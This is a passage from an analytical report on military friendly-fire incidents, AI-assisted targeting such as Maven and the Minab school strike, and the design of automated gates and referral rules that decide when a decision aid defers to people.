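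The captain's behaviour suggests that information mattered to him. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited about two more minutes because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. An accurate report that the aircraft was climbing steadily might have persuaded him to wait longer, although he had little time left.

Crist sent the adviser a letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense withdrew on Crowe's advice. When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the sailors and not on Aegis. The final report concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. That conclusion addresses whether the device was reliable, but not whether its design suited a captain who had less than a minute to make his final decision.

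Crowe himself made some of the sharpest criticisms of the display. The large screens that the captain and his senior officers used could not show altitude as it changed, so they had to check a smaller readout or rely on what others told them. Crowe and the Secretary of Defense tried a mock-up, and Crowe concluded that a captain needed a way to separate vital information from the rest. He wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The investigation also recommended finding a way to make the IFF setting follow the selected aircraft automatically.

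The display cannot fully explain the shootdown. A Los Angeles Times editorial, *Tragedy Without Blame*, noted that at least one other American ship nearby had the same information and read it correctly. But the crew of the *Vincennes* was working during a gun battle. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots to aim the other threw books and equipment around the control room.

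Their orders and recent experience gave the crew of the USS *Vincennes* reason to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit the American frigate *Stark* the year before, and the Navy had since told captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. In the month before the accident, American ships in the region issued 150 challenges, 125 to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Someone who knew those figures would reasonably have expected the next aircraft the ship challenged to be military.

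The *Vincennes* had also left for the Gulf at short notice and missed two exercises designed for ships going there. The captain had moved his most trusted air-defence officer to a seat beside him, where the officer also had to relay reports by radio. This left a less experienced officer coordinating the ship's air defence. The change had worked in exercises, but Crist concluded that in combat it removed a check on the information reaching the captain.

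### The *Gettysburg*, 2024

In December 2024 the *Gettysburg*, which also uses Aegis, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025.

The ship's identification equipment and data links were degraded, but the crew believed both were working. Such faults can make a friendly aircraft look suspicious. A missing IFF reply means little when the equipment is unreliable, but it looks like evidence of an enemy to a crew that thinks the equipment is sound. The Tornado's crew similarly did not know that their transponder had failed.

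The *Gettysburg* had also trained little with the other units in its force. In this report's terms, the degraded equipment is a device fault and the lack of joint training is a failure of the fielding organisation. The crew's false belief is harder to classify, because it could have come from a poor display of the equipment's condition, poor checking or both.

Investigators nevertheless found that the captain's decision to fire was neither reasonable nor prudent. In the *Vincennes* case, investigators had found the captain's decision reasonable and prudent, given what his crew had told him. The equipment faults still matter, because working links might have prevented the shot even under the same captain.

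### Army and Navy rules

Unlike the Army, the Navy preferred to have people identify aircraft. Several trained sailors take part in the identification on an Aegis ship, even when the computer could do it. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to have other units look at any contact that did not reply. If time was short, crews were to assume the contact was an enemy.

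Patriot's computer also treated the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a threat. This sign becomes weaker as more friendly aircraft fly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 campaign, and the Defense Science Board found that the encrypted form of IFF "performed very poorly". If it had failed on just 1 per cent of sorties, 410 friendly flights would have given no reply, compared with nine enemy missiles, so an object that did not reply would have had only a 2 per cent chance of being an enemy.

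Checking flight profile as well as silence reduces the number of friendly aircraft mistaken for missiles. If 1 per cent of the silent friendly flights also moved like a missile, about four would remain alongside the nine real missiles, and nearly a third of apparent missiles would be friendly aircraft. Both failure rates are invented. A person who approved each shot using only silence and flight profile would do no better than the computer. Requiring approval helps if the person has other information, such as flight plans or a working link to another radar, and enough time to use it.

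In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) define "positive human control" as requiring that a decision to fire rest on conscious problem solving, not on uncritical acceptance of the computer's recommendation. By that standard, a battery in semi-automatic mode may not be under human control. Hawley would keep the automatic mode, because a large missile attack could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot, but he objects to using it without regard to what else is in the sky.

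### What changed after 2003

The quickest change came after the F/A-18 was hit, when the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing at anything without its permission, even in self-defence. The crews fired no more missiles in that war, but they also faced no more ballistic missiles, so nobody learned whether permission would have arrived in time. Hawley thought it often would not. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

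The Army also rewrote the software and, to give battalions a better picture of the airspace, tried out a new control centre modelled on those of Aegis ships. When it tested both in 2006, friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The test crews had not been properly trained, which Hawley admits undermined the results, so the tests do not prove that the new software was useless. The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use the software than current standards provided. The request to release the software mostly left these problems out.

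*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (2007), by Hawley and Mares, draws on more than ten years of Navy research that followed the *Vincennes* accident. The Navy had concluded that crews need deep technical and tactical knowledge to understand their situation, as well as practice in adapting to unclear situations and working as a team. Hawley and Mares cautioned that adding the 2003 accidents to training drills would not be enough, because the next surprise would probably be different. They also recognised that crews might come to distrust a system that is usually right.

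By 2017 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added checks on firing decisions. Its courses included situations like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the computer's labels. But the courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Hawley reported that the same kinds of incident still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. The changes probably helped with familiar failures, but there is less reason to think they prepared crews for new ones.

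Some remedies did not depend on the Patriot crews. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning work for every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors for friendly aircraft and a lasting repair to the encrypted IFF, which had already performed poorly in many exercises.

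The Navy's response in 1988 also involved both equipment and people. *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the Secretary of Defense had promised to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. Better displays would probably have helped the captain more than the tests, because the tests could only screen the people who told him what the displays showed.

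### How often crews get it wrong

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent, which the Army called unacceptable. That rate would have been lower if Iraq had fired more missiles, even if the crews had made the same mistakes. Across 41,000 sorties, the same two accidents amount to one in 20,500. The Defense Science Board estimated that some 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate per observation lower still.

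Investigators cannot calculate the crews' error rate from these figures without also knowing how often the computer wrongly reported a threat and how often a crew recognised the mistake and held fire. With two accidents, Patriot crews caught none of the false threats if the system reported only two in the whole war, but 96 per cent if it reported 50. The *Vincennes* record has the same gap, because it covers the one airliner destroyed but not how many others American crews had suspected and then correctly left alone.

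Three American F-15E fighters lost over Kuwait in March 2026, and an F-16 lost on 4 December, may add to these cases. Nobody can divide responsibility for these losses until investigators establish what the air-defence crews saw and believed. Early official statements are unreliable. Crowe first announced that Flight 655 had been diving outside its normal corridor at more than 500 miles an hour, but the investigation found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

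## AI-assisted targeting in recent wars

An air-defence crew judges one radar contact at a time, often in under a minute. Armies planning a bombing campaign use software to compile lists of thousands of targets, and many people check those lists in turn. The main American program, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

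### How Maven turns files into proposed targets

The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describe the main steps:

1. Analysts write a record for each site, often years before a war. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the main database, and each record has an agency responsible for updating it.
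2. Maven brings these records together with satellite images, radar and reports from human sources. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, scans and summarises documents for it.
3. Maven suggests targets, gives their coordinates and ranks them by importance.
4. Intelligence staff and military lawyers vet the targets, and a commander approves them, usually a three-star officer. Reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike.
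5. A crew launches the weapon, and analysts assess what it hit.

The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* reports that Maven can also recommend weapons and has a function for evaluating the legal grounds for a strike. The software therefore also does some of the work in step 4, although people still sign off.

Albergotti notes that the military designed most of its AI to find unknown or moving targets. For a building already in the database, Maven mainly retrieves the record, ranks it and helps staff plan the strike, so its output can be no more accurate than that record.

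### Minutes per target

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The time available to check each target is the staff's total working time divided by the number of checks:

minutes per check = (reviewers × minutes each works) ÷ (targets × checks per target)

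Fifty reviewers working 12 hours each would have 36 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. If three of them had to check every target separately, each would have 12 minutes per target. A single commander who had to approve all 1,000 in a day would have 86 seconds for each, working all 24 hours. At the campaign's average of about 342 targets a day, the 50 reviewers would have 105 minutes per target.

Planners had chosen many of the first day's targets in advance, so they could have spread the checks over a longer period. A week would have given those 50 reviewers more than four hours per target. But officials told the Los Angeles Times that the demand for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets.

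Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters that ran the war, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. In a 12-hour day, ten people could spend about seven minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while one person could spend only 43 seconds.

Software can speed up target preparation without shortening the checks. If a target takes three staff hours to prepare and one to check, 100 people working 12 hours each can handle 300 targets. If software cuts preparation to five minutes, the same people can handle about 1,100 and still spend an hour checking each one. The checks get shorter only if commanders want still more targets or move the freed staff elsewhere. Officials said that Maven had cut hours of work on target lists to several minutes. Commanders could decide how much of the saved time went to checking.

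### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2016 it had its own fence and entrances, and by 2018 satellite images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

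Nearly everything known about how the school became a target comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Their accounts point to four possible causes.

The New York Times (2026) reported in March that CENTCOM officers produced the coordinates for the Iranian school from DIA data that labelled the building a military target. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that had no link to the target database. Staff then reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry, according to The Decoder. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and high-threat targets first and left many fixed sites unverified, Aydogan (2026) explains in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. That order made military sense because a missile launcher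 can move overnight, but it meant that the oldest information was about buildings, whose use can change.

The school entered Maven under its old classification, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information, but investigators could not establish why they had expected this. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

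People also ignore warnings. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises a CNN report that the target databases marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review. Senior commanders approved strikes anyway, for what two sources called "expediency". If both accounts are right, the staff made an omission error by relying on Maven to warn them, while their commanders ignored a warning from another system.

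The remaining cause, tempo, probably explains why commanders bypassed the warnings, but it can't explain why reviewers kept the school on the list in the years before the war, when they had plenty of time. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a recent image or search for the address. Albergotti reports that public information showed a school on the site.

### Was AI to blame?

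The early and later press accounts emphasize different causes, but they are compatible because people can rely too heavily on a program that is working as its makers intended. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation were citing over-reliance on AI.

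Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because it could have compared old and new images or searched the internet. The military had software for comparing images, but reviewers commonly sent it only targets that already looked odd to them, and a reviewer with an old file had little reason to find this one odd.

The same kind of mistake happened in 1999, long before Maven, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for an arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that such casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said that AI can speed up this type of error if it merely copies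 existing tasks.

Claude's role is unclear. According to The New York Times, it does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Anthropic's chief executive said in an interview that he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran, and that a human makes the final decision. Amnesty International USA accused him of shifting the blame to an unnamed person. His answer is consistent with what officials have described, but it gives little information about how much that person could have known.

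### What the Pentagon has released

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, O'Connor reports. It has made few statements on the record. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside CENTCOM (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). In May, the head of CENTCOM, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026).

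The general submitted a report in April. A US official told Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that it had been delayed since then because the failures went back years and needed more examination. Other officials said in October that the Pentagon planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* adds that a House defence bill would require the department to give a committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. That deadline would have no effect while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing.

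### Wrong data or a wrong model

When a program recommends a school as a target, people call it a device failure, whether the program correctly processed a false record or drew a false conclusion from accurate ones. Investigators can tell which happened by correcting the record and running the program again. The data were at fault if the school drops off the list, and the model was at fault if it stays on.

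According to published accounts, the failure at Minab was in the data. Military experts told Albergotti that the school would have come off the target list if its record had identified it as a school. A better model for ranking targets would not have helped, and might even have ranked the school higher because its record described it as a "naval facility".

The failure was still arguably in part a device fault, because stale records were foreseeable. American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and Jack Shanahan, the general who first led the Maven project, says that supplying current and accurate data has been its biggest challenge from the start. If a targeting aid is meant to work with the files that armies actually have, it ought to show how old they are. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target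 and flags inconsistencies, and it has already caught some, a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times. Whether Palantir should have built this check earlier depends on what the Pentagon had asked for, and Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features to protect civilians.

Another incident may be closer to a model failure. In September CNN reported that AI-generated intelligence had led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces were already moving to force an inspection of the ship when the mistake emerged, according to Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, an Arabic summary of O'Connor's article. But a false report fed into the program could have produced the same result.

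### Lavender in Gaza

Israel has used AI-assisted targeting for years, and the Washington Institute names two of its systems, Gospel and Lavender. Gospel reportedly recommends buildings as targets, while Lavender rates people. The best-known account of Lavender is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

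According to those officers, Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants early in the war. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct, and the army then approved the system for wide use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

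At 20 seconds per name, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes per name, the review would take some 6,200 hours, or a little over ten days for 50 people working 12-hour shifts. That would be a considerable but feasible effort during a war. A 10 per cent error rate would mean about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. If the sample used to estimate that rate had 300 names, sampling error alone could mean the true number was between roughly 2,400 and 5,000.

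Checking a target's sex catches a mistake only when the person marked is a woman, so the check may have caught almost none of the errors even if every officer did it conscientiously. The officers were hardly exercising the judgement that experiments on over-reliance measure, because they had almost no information to base it on.

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful.

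The officers described errors in both Lavender's data and its model. The system misidentified some people because outdated records linked their phones to militants who had previously owned them. The model misclassified others, such as police and civil defence workers, because they behaved like militants. A source also said that the developers had included civil defence workers among the examples of Hamas members used to train the system, so some of the model's mistakes originated in its training data. Either kind of error could by itself produce a 10 per cent error rate, but more current phone records would correct only the first.

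### Why nobody can compute the shares

Dividing responsibility for Minab requires an estimate of what would have happened if each cause had been absent. Suppose that a correct file would certainly have saved the school, and that a proper review of the old file would have had a 50 per cent chance of saving it. If each fault's share is the average reduction in risk from correcting it first and from correcting it second, the file accounts for 75 per cent of the responsibility and the review for 25 per cent. If the review's chance was 90 per cent, the split is 55 to 45. The review's actual chance depends on what reviewers would have seen on their screens, which nobody outside the investigation knows.

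A single strike also isn't enough to calculate an error rate or the reviewers' catch rate. If the school had been the only mistake among 1,000 targets, 99.9 per cent of them would have been right, but nobody has published a count of mistakes among the other targets. The number of bad targets the reviewers removed, which is needed for the catch rate, is also unknown. For Lavender, the accuracy figure is disputed and there is no record of how many names the officers rejected.

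These records would answer most of the open questions about Minab:

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Why did the school stay on the list after 2019? | Every version of its file, with the date of each review and the images used |
| What did Maven contribute? | Its logs for the site, and a rerun with a corrected file |
| How carefully did people check? | Time spent on each target, and every target that reviewers removed |
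| How much did the tempo matter? | The orders that set the deadline, and each decision to bypass a warning |
| How many other targets were wrong? | A later assessment of a random sample of the sites struck |

In July, US senator Kaine (2026) asked Hegseth for some of this information, including why the school remained on the list and what procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target. The last row would take the most work. If analysts checked a random sample of 300 of the 13,000 sites and found no mistakes, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent were wrong, which still allows for nearly 130 mistaken targets.

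A routine military review could supply part of this evidence. After a notable strike, DIA analysts almost always review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered that review for Minab by early July, and that CENTCOM had restricted access to the interviews with those involved. A US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace the review. Other sources said both could have gone ahead at once, and that the interviews could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes avoid another mistake.

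### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on human control is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 90-day deadline for updating it, set in June 2026, had passed by late September.

The directive would have been little help in Minab. It applies to weapons that select or engage targets with some autonomy, whereas Maven is planning software and the Tomahawks flew to coordinates that officers had approved. Cooper said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, and according to published accounts, they did so in Minab. The directive does not set a minimum time for making such a decision or a maximum age for the intelligence behind it.

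## How automated gates work

Software could enforce a maximum age for the intelligence behind a strike. If nobody had reviewed a target's file in the past year, the software could block the target or send the file back to an analyst. Such a check is called a gate, and designers can build it in several ways.

### Five kinds of gate

| Gate | What goes in | Rule | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
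| Hard block | Measurements or facts about the case | Every condition must hold | The action, or no action |
| Warning with override | The same | Warn if any condition fails | A warning that the operator can obey or dismiss |
| Withheld advice | The aid's answer and its confidence | Confidence must reach a threshold | The answer, or a notice that the aid offers none |
| Referral | The same | The same | The aid's own decision, or a case for a person to decide |
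| Release test | A version of the software and a set of test cases | The version must score high enough | Release, or return to the developers |

The rule on old target files could be a hard block or a warning. The Therac-20's separate circuits were a hard block that could keep the beam off no matter what the operator typed. Hard blocks suit conditions that a machine can measure reliably and that have few legitimate exceptions. A warning, such as a drug alert or the "in-envelope" indicator that Ault's team suggested for the F-4, allows exceptions, but operators can dismiss it out of habit.

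When a program only withholds uncertain advice, a person still decides every case, but with referral the program alone decides the cases on which it is confident.

A release test checks software before anyone uses it, but a bad version can pass by luck. If a version must get through 100 test cases without a failure, one that fails in 1 per cent of cases will pass 37 per cent of the time. If its developers submit it unchanged five times, with new test cases each time, it has a 90 per cent chance of passing at least once. Testers would need about 300 cases to catch it 95 per cent of the time on a single attempt.

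A Dutch program for reading mammograms is a complete example of referral. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (Radiological Society of North America, 2025) describes how the program estimates the probability of cancer for each exam and the uncertainty of that estimate. When the uncertainty is low, the program reports the exam as normal if the probability is low and recalls the woman for more tests if it is high. Two radiologists read all the other exams.

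The researchers applied this rule to 41,469 old exams, using half to choose the thresholds and half to test them. The program would have decided 38 per cent of exams alone. The recall rate would have been 23.6 per 1,000 instead of 23.9, and the cancer detection rate 6.6 per 1,000 instead of 6.7.

### The arithmetic of referral

Let *s* be the share of cases that the gate releases for the aid to decide, *r* the aid's error rate on those cases, and *h* people's error rate on the rest. The total error rate is

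*s*·*r* + (1 − *s*)·*h*

Suppose an aid errs in 100 of 1,000 cases. A gate releases 800 cases, including 32 of the errors, so *r*, the error rate among released cases, is 4 per cent. It refers the other 200 to people. The aid would have made 68 errors on these cases. If people err on 20 per cent of them, they make 40 errors, and the total is 32 + 40 = 72.

Those 40 errors include cases the aid got wrong and cases it got right. If people err equally often in both, they correct about 54 of the aid's 68 errors but get about 26 of the 132 cases it got right wrong, for a net reduction of 28 errors.

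At an error rate of 34 per cent, people make 68 errors on the referred cases, as many as the aid would have made, so the gate does not reduce the total. At 40 per cent they make 80, and the total rises to 112. A referral gate therefore improves on the aid alone only if people do better than the aid on the cases they receive, regardless of how well they do on average.

### Why referred cases are harder

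The gate selects the cases on which the aid has least confidence. If the aid's confidence tracks its accuracy, it does worse on these cases than on the rest. In the example, it errs on 34 per cent of referred cases and 10 per cent of all cases. The Dutch program scored 0.96 at ranking exams by risk on the mammograms it was certain about and 0.87 on the others (1 is perfect).

Cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too, because a blurred scan or an ambiguous sentence is difficult for anyone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked American adults to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Without AI, participants judged 68.9 per cent of statements correctly. When they saw that the AI had rated a statement as equally likely to be true or false, they were right 62 per cent of the time. That was still better than the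 AI's 50 per cent, so these cases were worth referring to people even though people found them harder.

A hospital that measures its staff on ordinary cases will therefore expect too much from a gate. Suppose the staff in the worked example would err on 10 per cent of all 1,000 cases. Using that figure for *h* predicts 52 errors in total, but the true number is 72, because the staff err on 20 per cent of the referred cases and 7.5 per cent of the others. The gate still helps, because the staff and the aid would each have made 100 errors alone.

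Referral can also change how well people perform. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three referral methods on chest X-rays, where collapsed lungs made up 3.2 per cent of the training images. When the methods referred 10 per cent of all cases, they referred 38 to 48 per cent of the collapsed lungs. If collapsed lungs were equally rare in the test images, they would have made up 12 to 16 per cent of the referred cases.

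Pesenti and colleagues tested how an unusual mix affects people by having 226 participants sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Participants correctly identified 72 per cent of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but 62 per cent when nine in ten were. They seem to have expected a more even mix and doubted themselves after a long run of the same answer. That explanation is tentative, and research on airport screening has found the opposite problem, in which people miss whatever is rare. The participants were also amateurs who received no feedback. Telling staff that the gate refers an unusual mix of cases would be a simple precaution.

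### Setting the threshold

A gate makes a false release when it lets a wrong decision through, and a false block when it stops or refers a right one. Raising the confidence that the gate requires reduces false releases and increases false blocks. Here is the worked example at three thresholds, assuming that people err on 20 per cent of whatever they receive:

| Confidence required | Cases released | False releases | Cases referred | False blocks | Total errors |
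|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 55 | 100 | 55 | 75 |
| Medium | 800 | 32 | 200 | 132 | 72 |
| High | 600 | 12 | 400 | 312 | 92 |

The high threshold has the fewest false releases and the most errors. Moving from medium to high sends another 200 cases to people. The aid would make 20 errors on these cases, but people make 40. The threshold is best where the aid and the people are equally likely to err on the next case.

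A false block costs more with a hard block, because nobody takes the action at all. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, set out the standard rule for choosing between a safe action and a risky one. If *p* is the probability that the risky action will turn out badly, allowing it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a false release. Blocking it costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false block. The two are equal when

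*p* = cost of a false block ÷ (cost of a false block + cost of a false release)

If a false release is nine times as bad as a false block, the gate should block any action with more than a 10 per cent chance of going wrong. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1 per cent.

The harm done by a false release or a mistaken block has to be judged, and experience may not correct a poor judgement. A false release leads to a visible accident, but after a hard block nobody finds out whether the action would have been right. An organisation that adjusts its threshold only after accidents will therefore tend to make it too strict.

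### When confidence is misleading

A well-calibrated aid is right in 90 per cent of the cases it rates at 90 per cent confidence, and likewise at every other level. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, which is why the Dutch researchers used a separate measure of uncertainty. A higher threshold compensates for overconfidence, but only if the aid still ranks cases in the right order.

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives the exact condition under which raising the threshold never makes the released cases less accurate. For any two confidence levels, the aid must be at least as accurate on cases above the higher level as on cases between the two. Suppose an aid is right in 95 per cent of cases rated between 80 and 90 per cent, but in 92 per cent of those rated higher. Raising the threshold from 80 to 90 per cent then removes the more accurate group, so accuracy among the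 released cases falls to 92 per cent.

Doku found such reversals in film recommendations. One confidence measure was based on how many past ratings the system had. When Doku tested it on a later period, raising the threshold caused as many reversals as withholding recommendations at random. The system had plenty of old ratings, but they described tastes that had since changed. Measures based on how recent the ratings were, or on whether several models agreed, reduced the reversals from three to one or two.

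Language models' stated confidence can be unreliable where a gate most depends on it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 24 quiz matches in which expert players worked with AI agents. When a player and the AI disagreed, the model's reported confidence was little better than chance as a guide.

A change in the mix of cases can also remove most of a gate's benefit. Suppose 100 of the 800 released cases now come from a ward where the aid is just as confident but is wrong 30 per cent of the time. Staff still receive 200 cases and see nothing unusual, but false releases rise from 32 to 58 and total errors from 72 to 98, almost as many as with no gate.

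Doku advises developers to check the ranking on held-back data before they switch a gate on. Held-back data from the same period would not reveal a later change, so someone also has to review a random sample of released cases. The sample must be fairly large, because in 100 released cases a reviewer would expect four errors before the change and about seven after it, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

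### Learning when to refer

A fixed confidence threshold does not account for how good the person is at each kind of case. With a threshold of 80 per cent, a gate wrongly refers a case to the person when the aid has a 70 per cent chance of being right and the person has only a 60 per cent chance. It also wrongly releases the aid's answer when the aid's chance is 90 per cent and the person's is 97.

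Research on "learning to defer" studies when a decision aid should refer a case to a person. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1957 work on programs that decline to answer. Madras and colleagues extended it in 2018 to cover what happens after the program declines. The best rule is to refer a case when the person is at least as likely as the aid to get it right.

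Training the program requires past cases with both the true answer and the person's answer. In a method that Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020, developers add "refer" to the list of possible answers, and training strengthens that option whenever the person was right. In use, the program refers a case to the person if "refer" scores at least as high as every ordinary answer.

Records of how people performed are essential to automated gates. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that even well-calibrated predictions from a person and a model do not in general reveal which is better at which cases. Alur and colleagues studied emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding and grouped those whom a class of simple models could not usefully tell apart. This reduced more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups. A hospital could then ask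 for a physician's opinion only in the groups where physicians' judgement had improved predictions.

A person's error rate also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. If *h* in the worked example rose by the same 11 points, from 20 to 31 per cent, total errors would rise from 72 to 94. Mou and colleagues designed a gate that uses the person's recent record to decide whether to refer the next case. It outperformed gates that assume a constant error rate, but the experts in the tests were simulated. The gate can use only referred cases whose true answers arrive soon enough, and a radiologist may wait months for a true answer.

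Agarwal and colleagues tested a gate with real people. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The gate let the AI decide when the estimate was below 33 or above 69 per cent, and referred the other statements to people. A variant that hid the estimate from people used slightly different limits.

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
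| People, with the AI's estimate for every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| Gate, with the estimate hidden on referred statements | 74.7% |
| Gate, with the estimate shown on referred statements | 74.9% |

Results were worse when a person approved every answer than when the AI worked alone, because people often departed from confident estimates that were right. The gate let people contribute to the uncertain statements while preventing them from introducing errors into the ones the AI was confident about.

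People add less when the model is better. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what the same participants would have achieved with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026 that had access to web search. The best gate would refer 13.9 per cent of statements to people instead of 45.5 per cent, and its advantage over full automation would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people decided every statement with Sol's help, they would be right 83.0 per cent of the time, compared with 86.4 per cent for Sol alone.

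These figures assume people would treat Sol's estimates as they treated GPT-4o's. Sol may also be better than its score, because 12 of the 20 supposed errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database. Professional fact-checkers might add more than the participants, who were members of the public.

### Withholding uncertain advice

McLaughlin and Spiess argue that an algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation when its prediction is least certain. A judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's recommendation faces extra criticism if the defendant commits a crime. She will therefore need stronger evidence to depart from the recommendation than to make the same decision alone, and she will leave some of what she knows about the defendant unused. This pressure matters most in borderline cases, where either choice could easily be wrong. An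 uncertain prediction adds little information in those cases, so withholding the recommendation loses little and lets the judge act on what she knows.

The argument depends on that pressure. If people treated a risk score purely as information and used it correctly, hiding it could only make their decisions worse.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested how withholding AI predictions affected 259 American clinicians. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with severe breathing problems, and a program predicted whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For conditions the program got wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62 per cent of the time without AI and 50 per cent of the time when they saw the wrong predictions.

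Another group of clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those predictions. Their accuracy partly recovered, but they were more likely than clinicians working without AI to leave patients who needed treatment untreated. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although everyone in the group had confirmed that the model could defer whether or not the patient had it. A missed treatment may harm these patients more than an unnecessary one.

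A hospital's gate would probably do less well, because it would have to estimate which predictions were wrong. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction, and only about 11 per cent of the predictions they hid were right.

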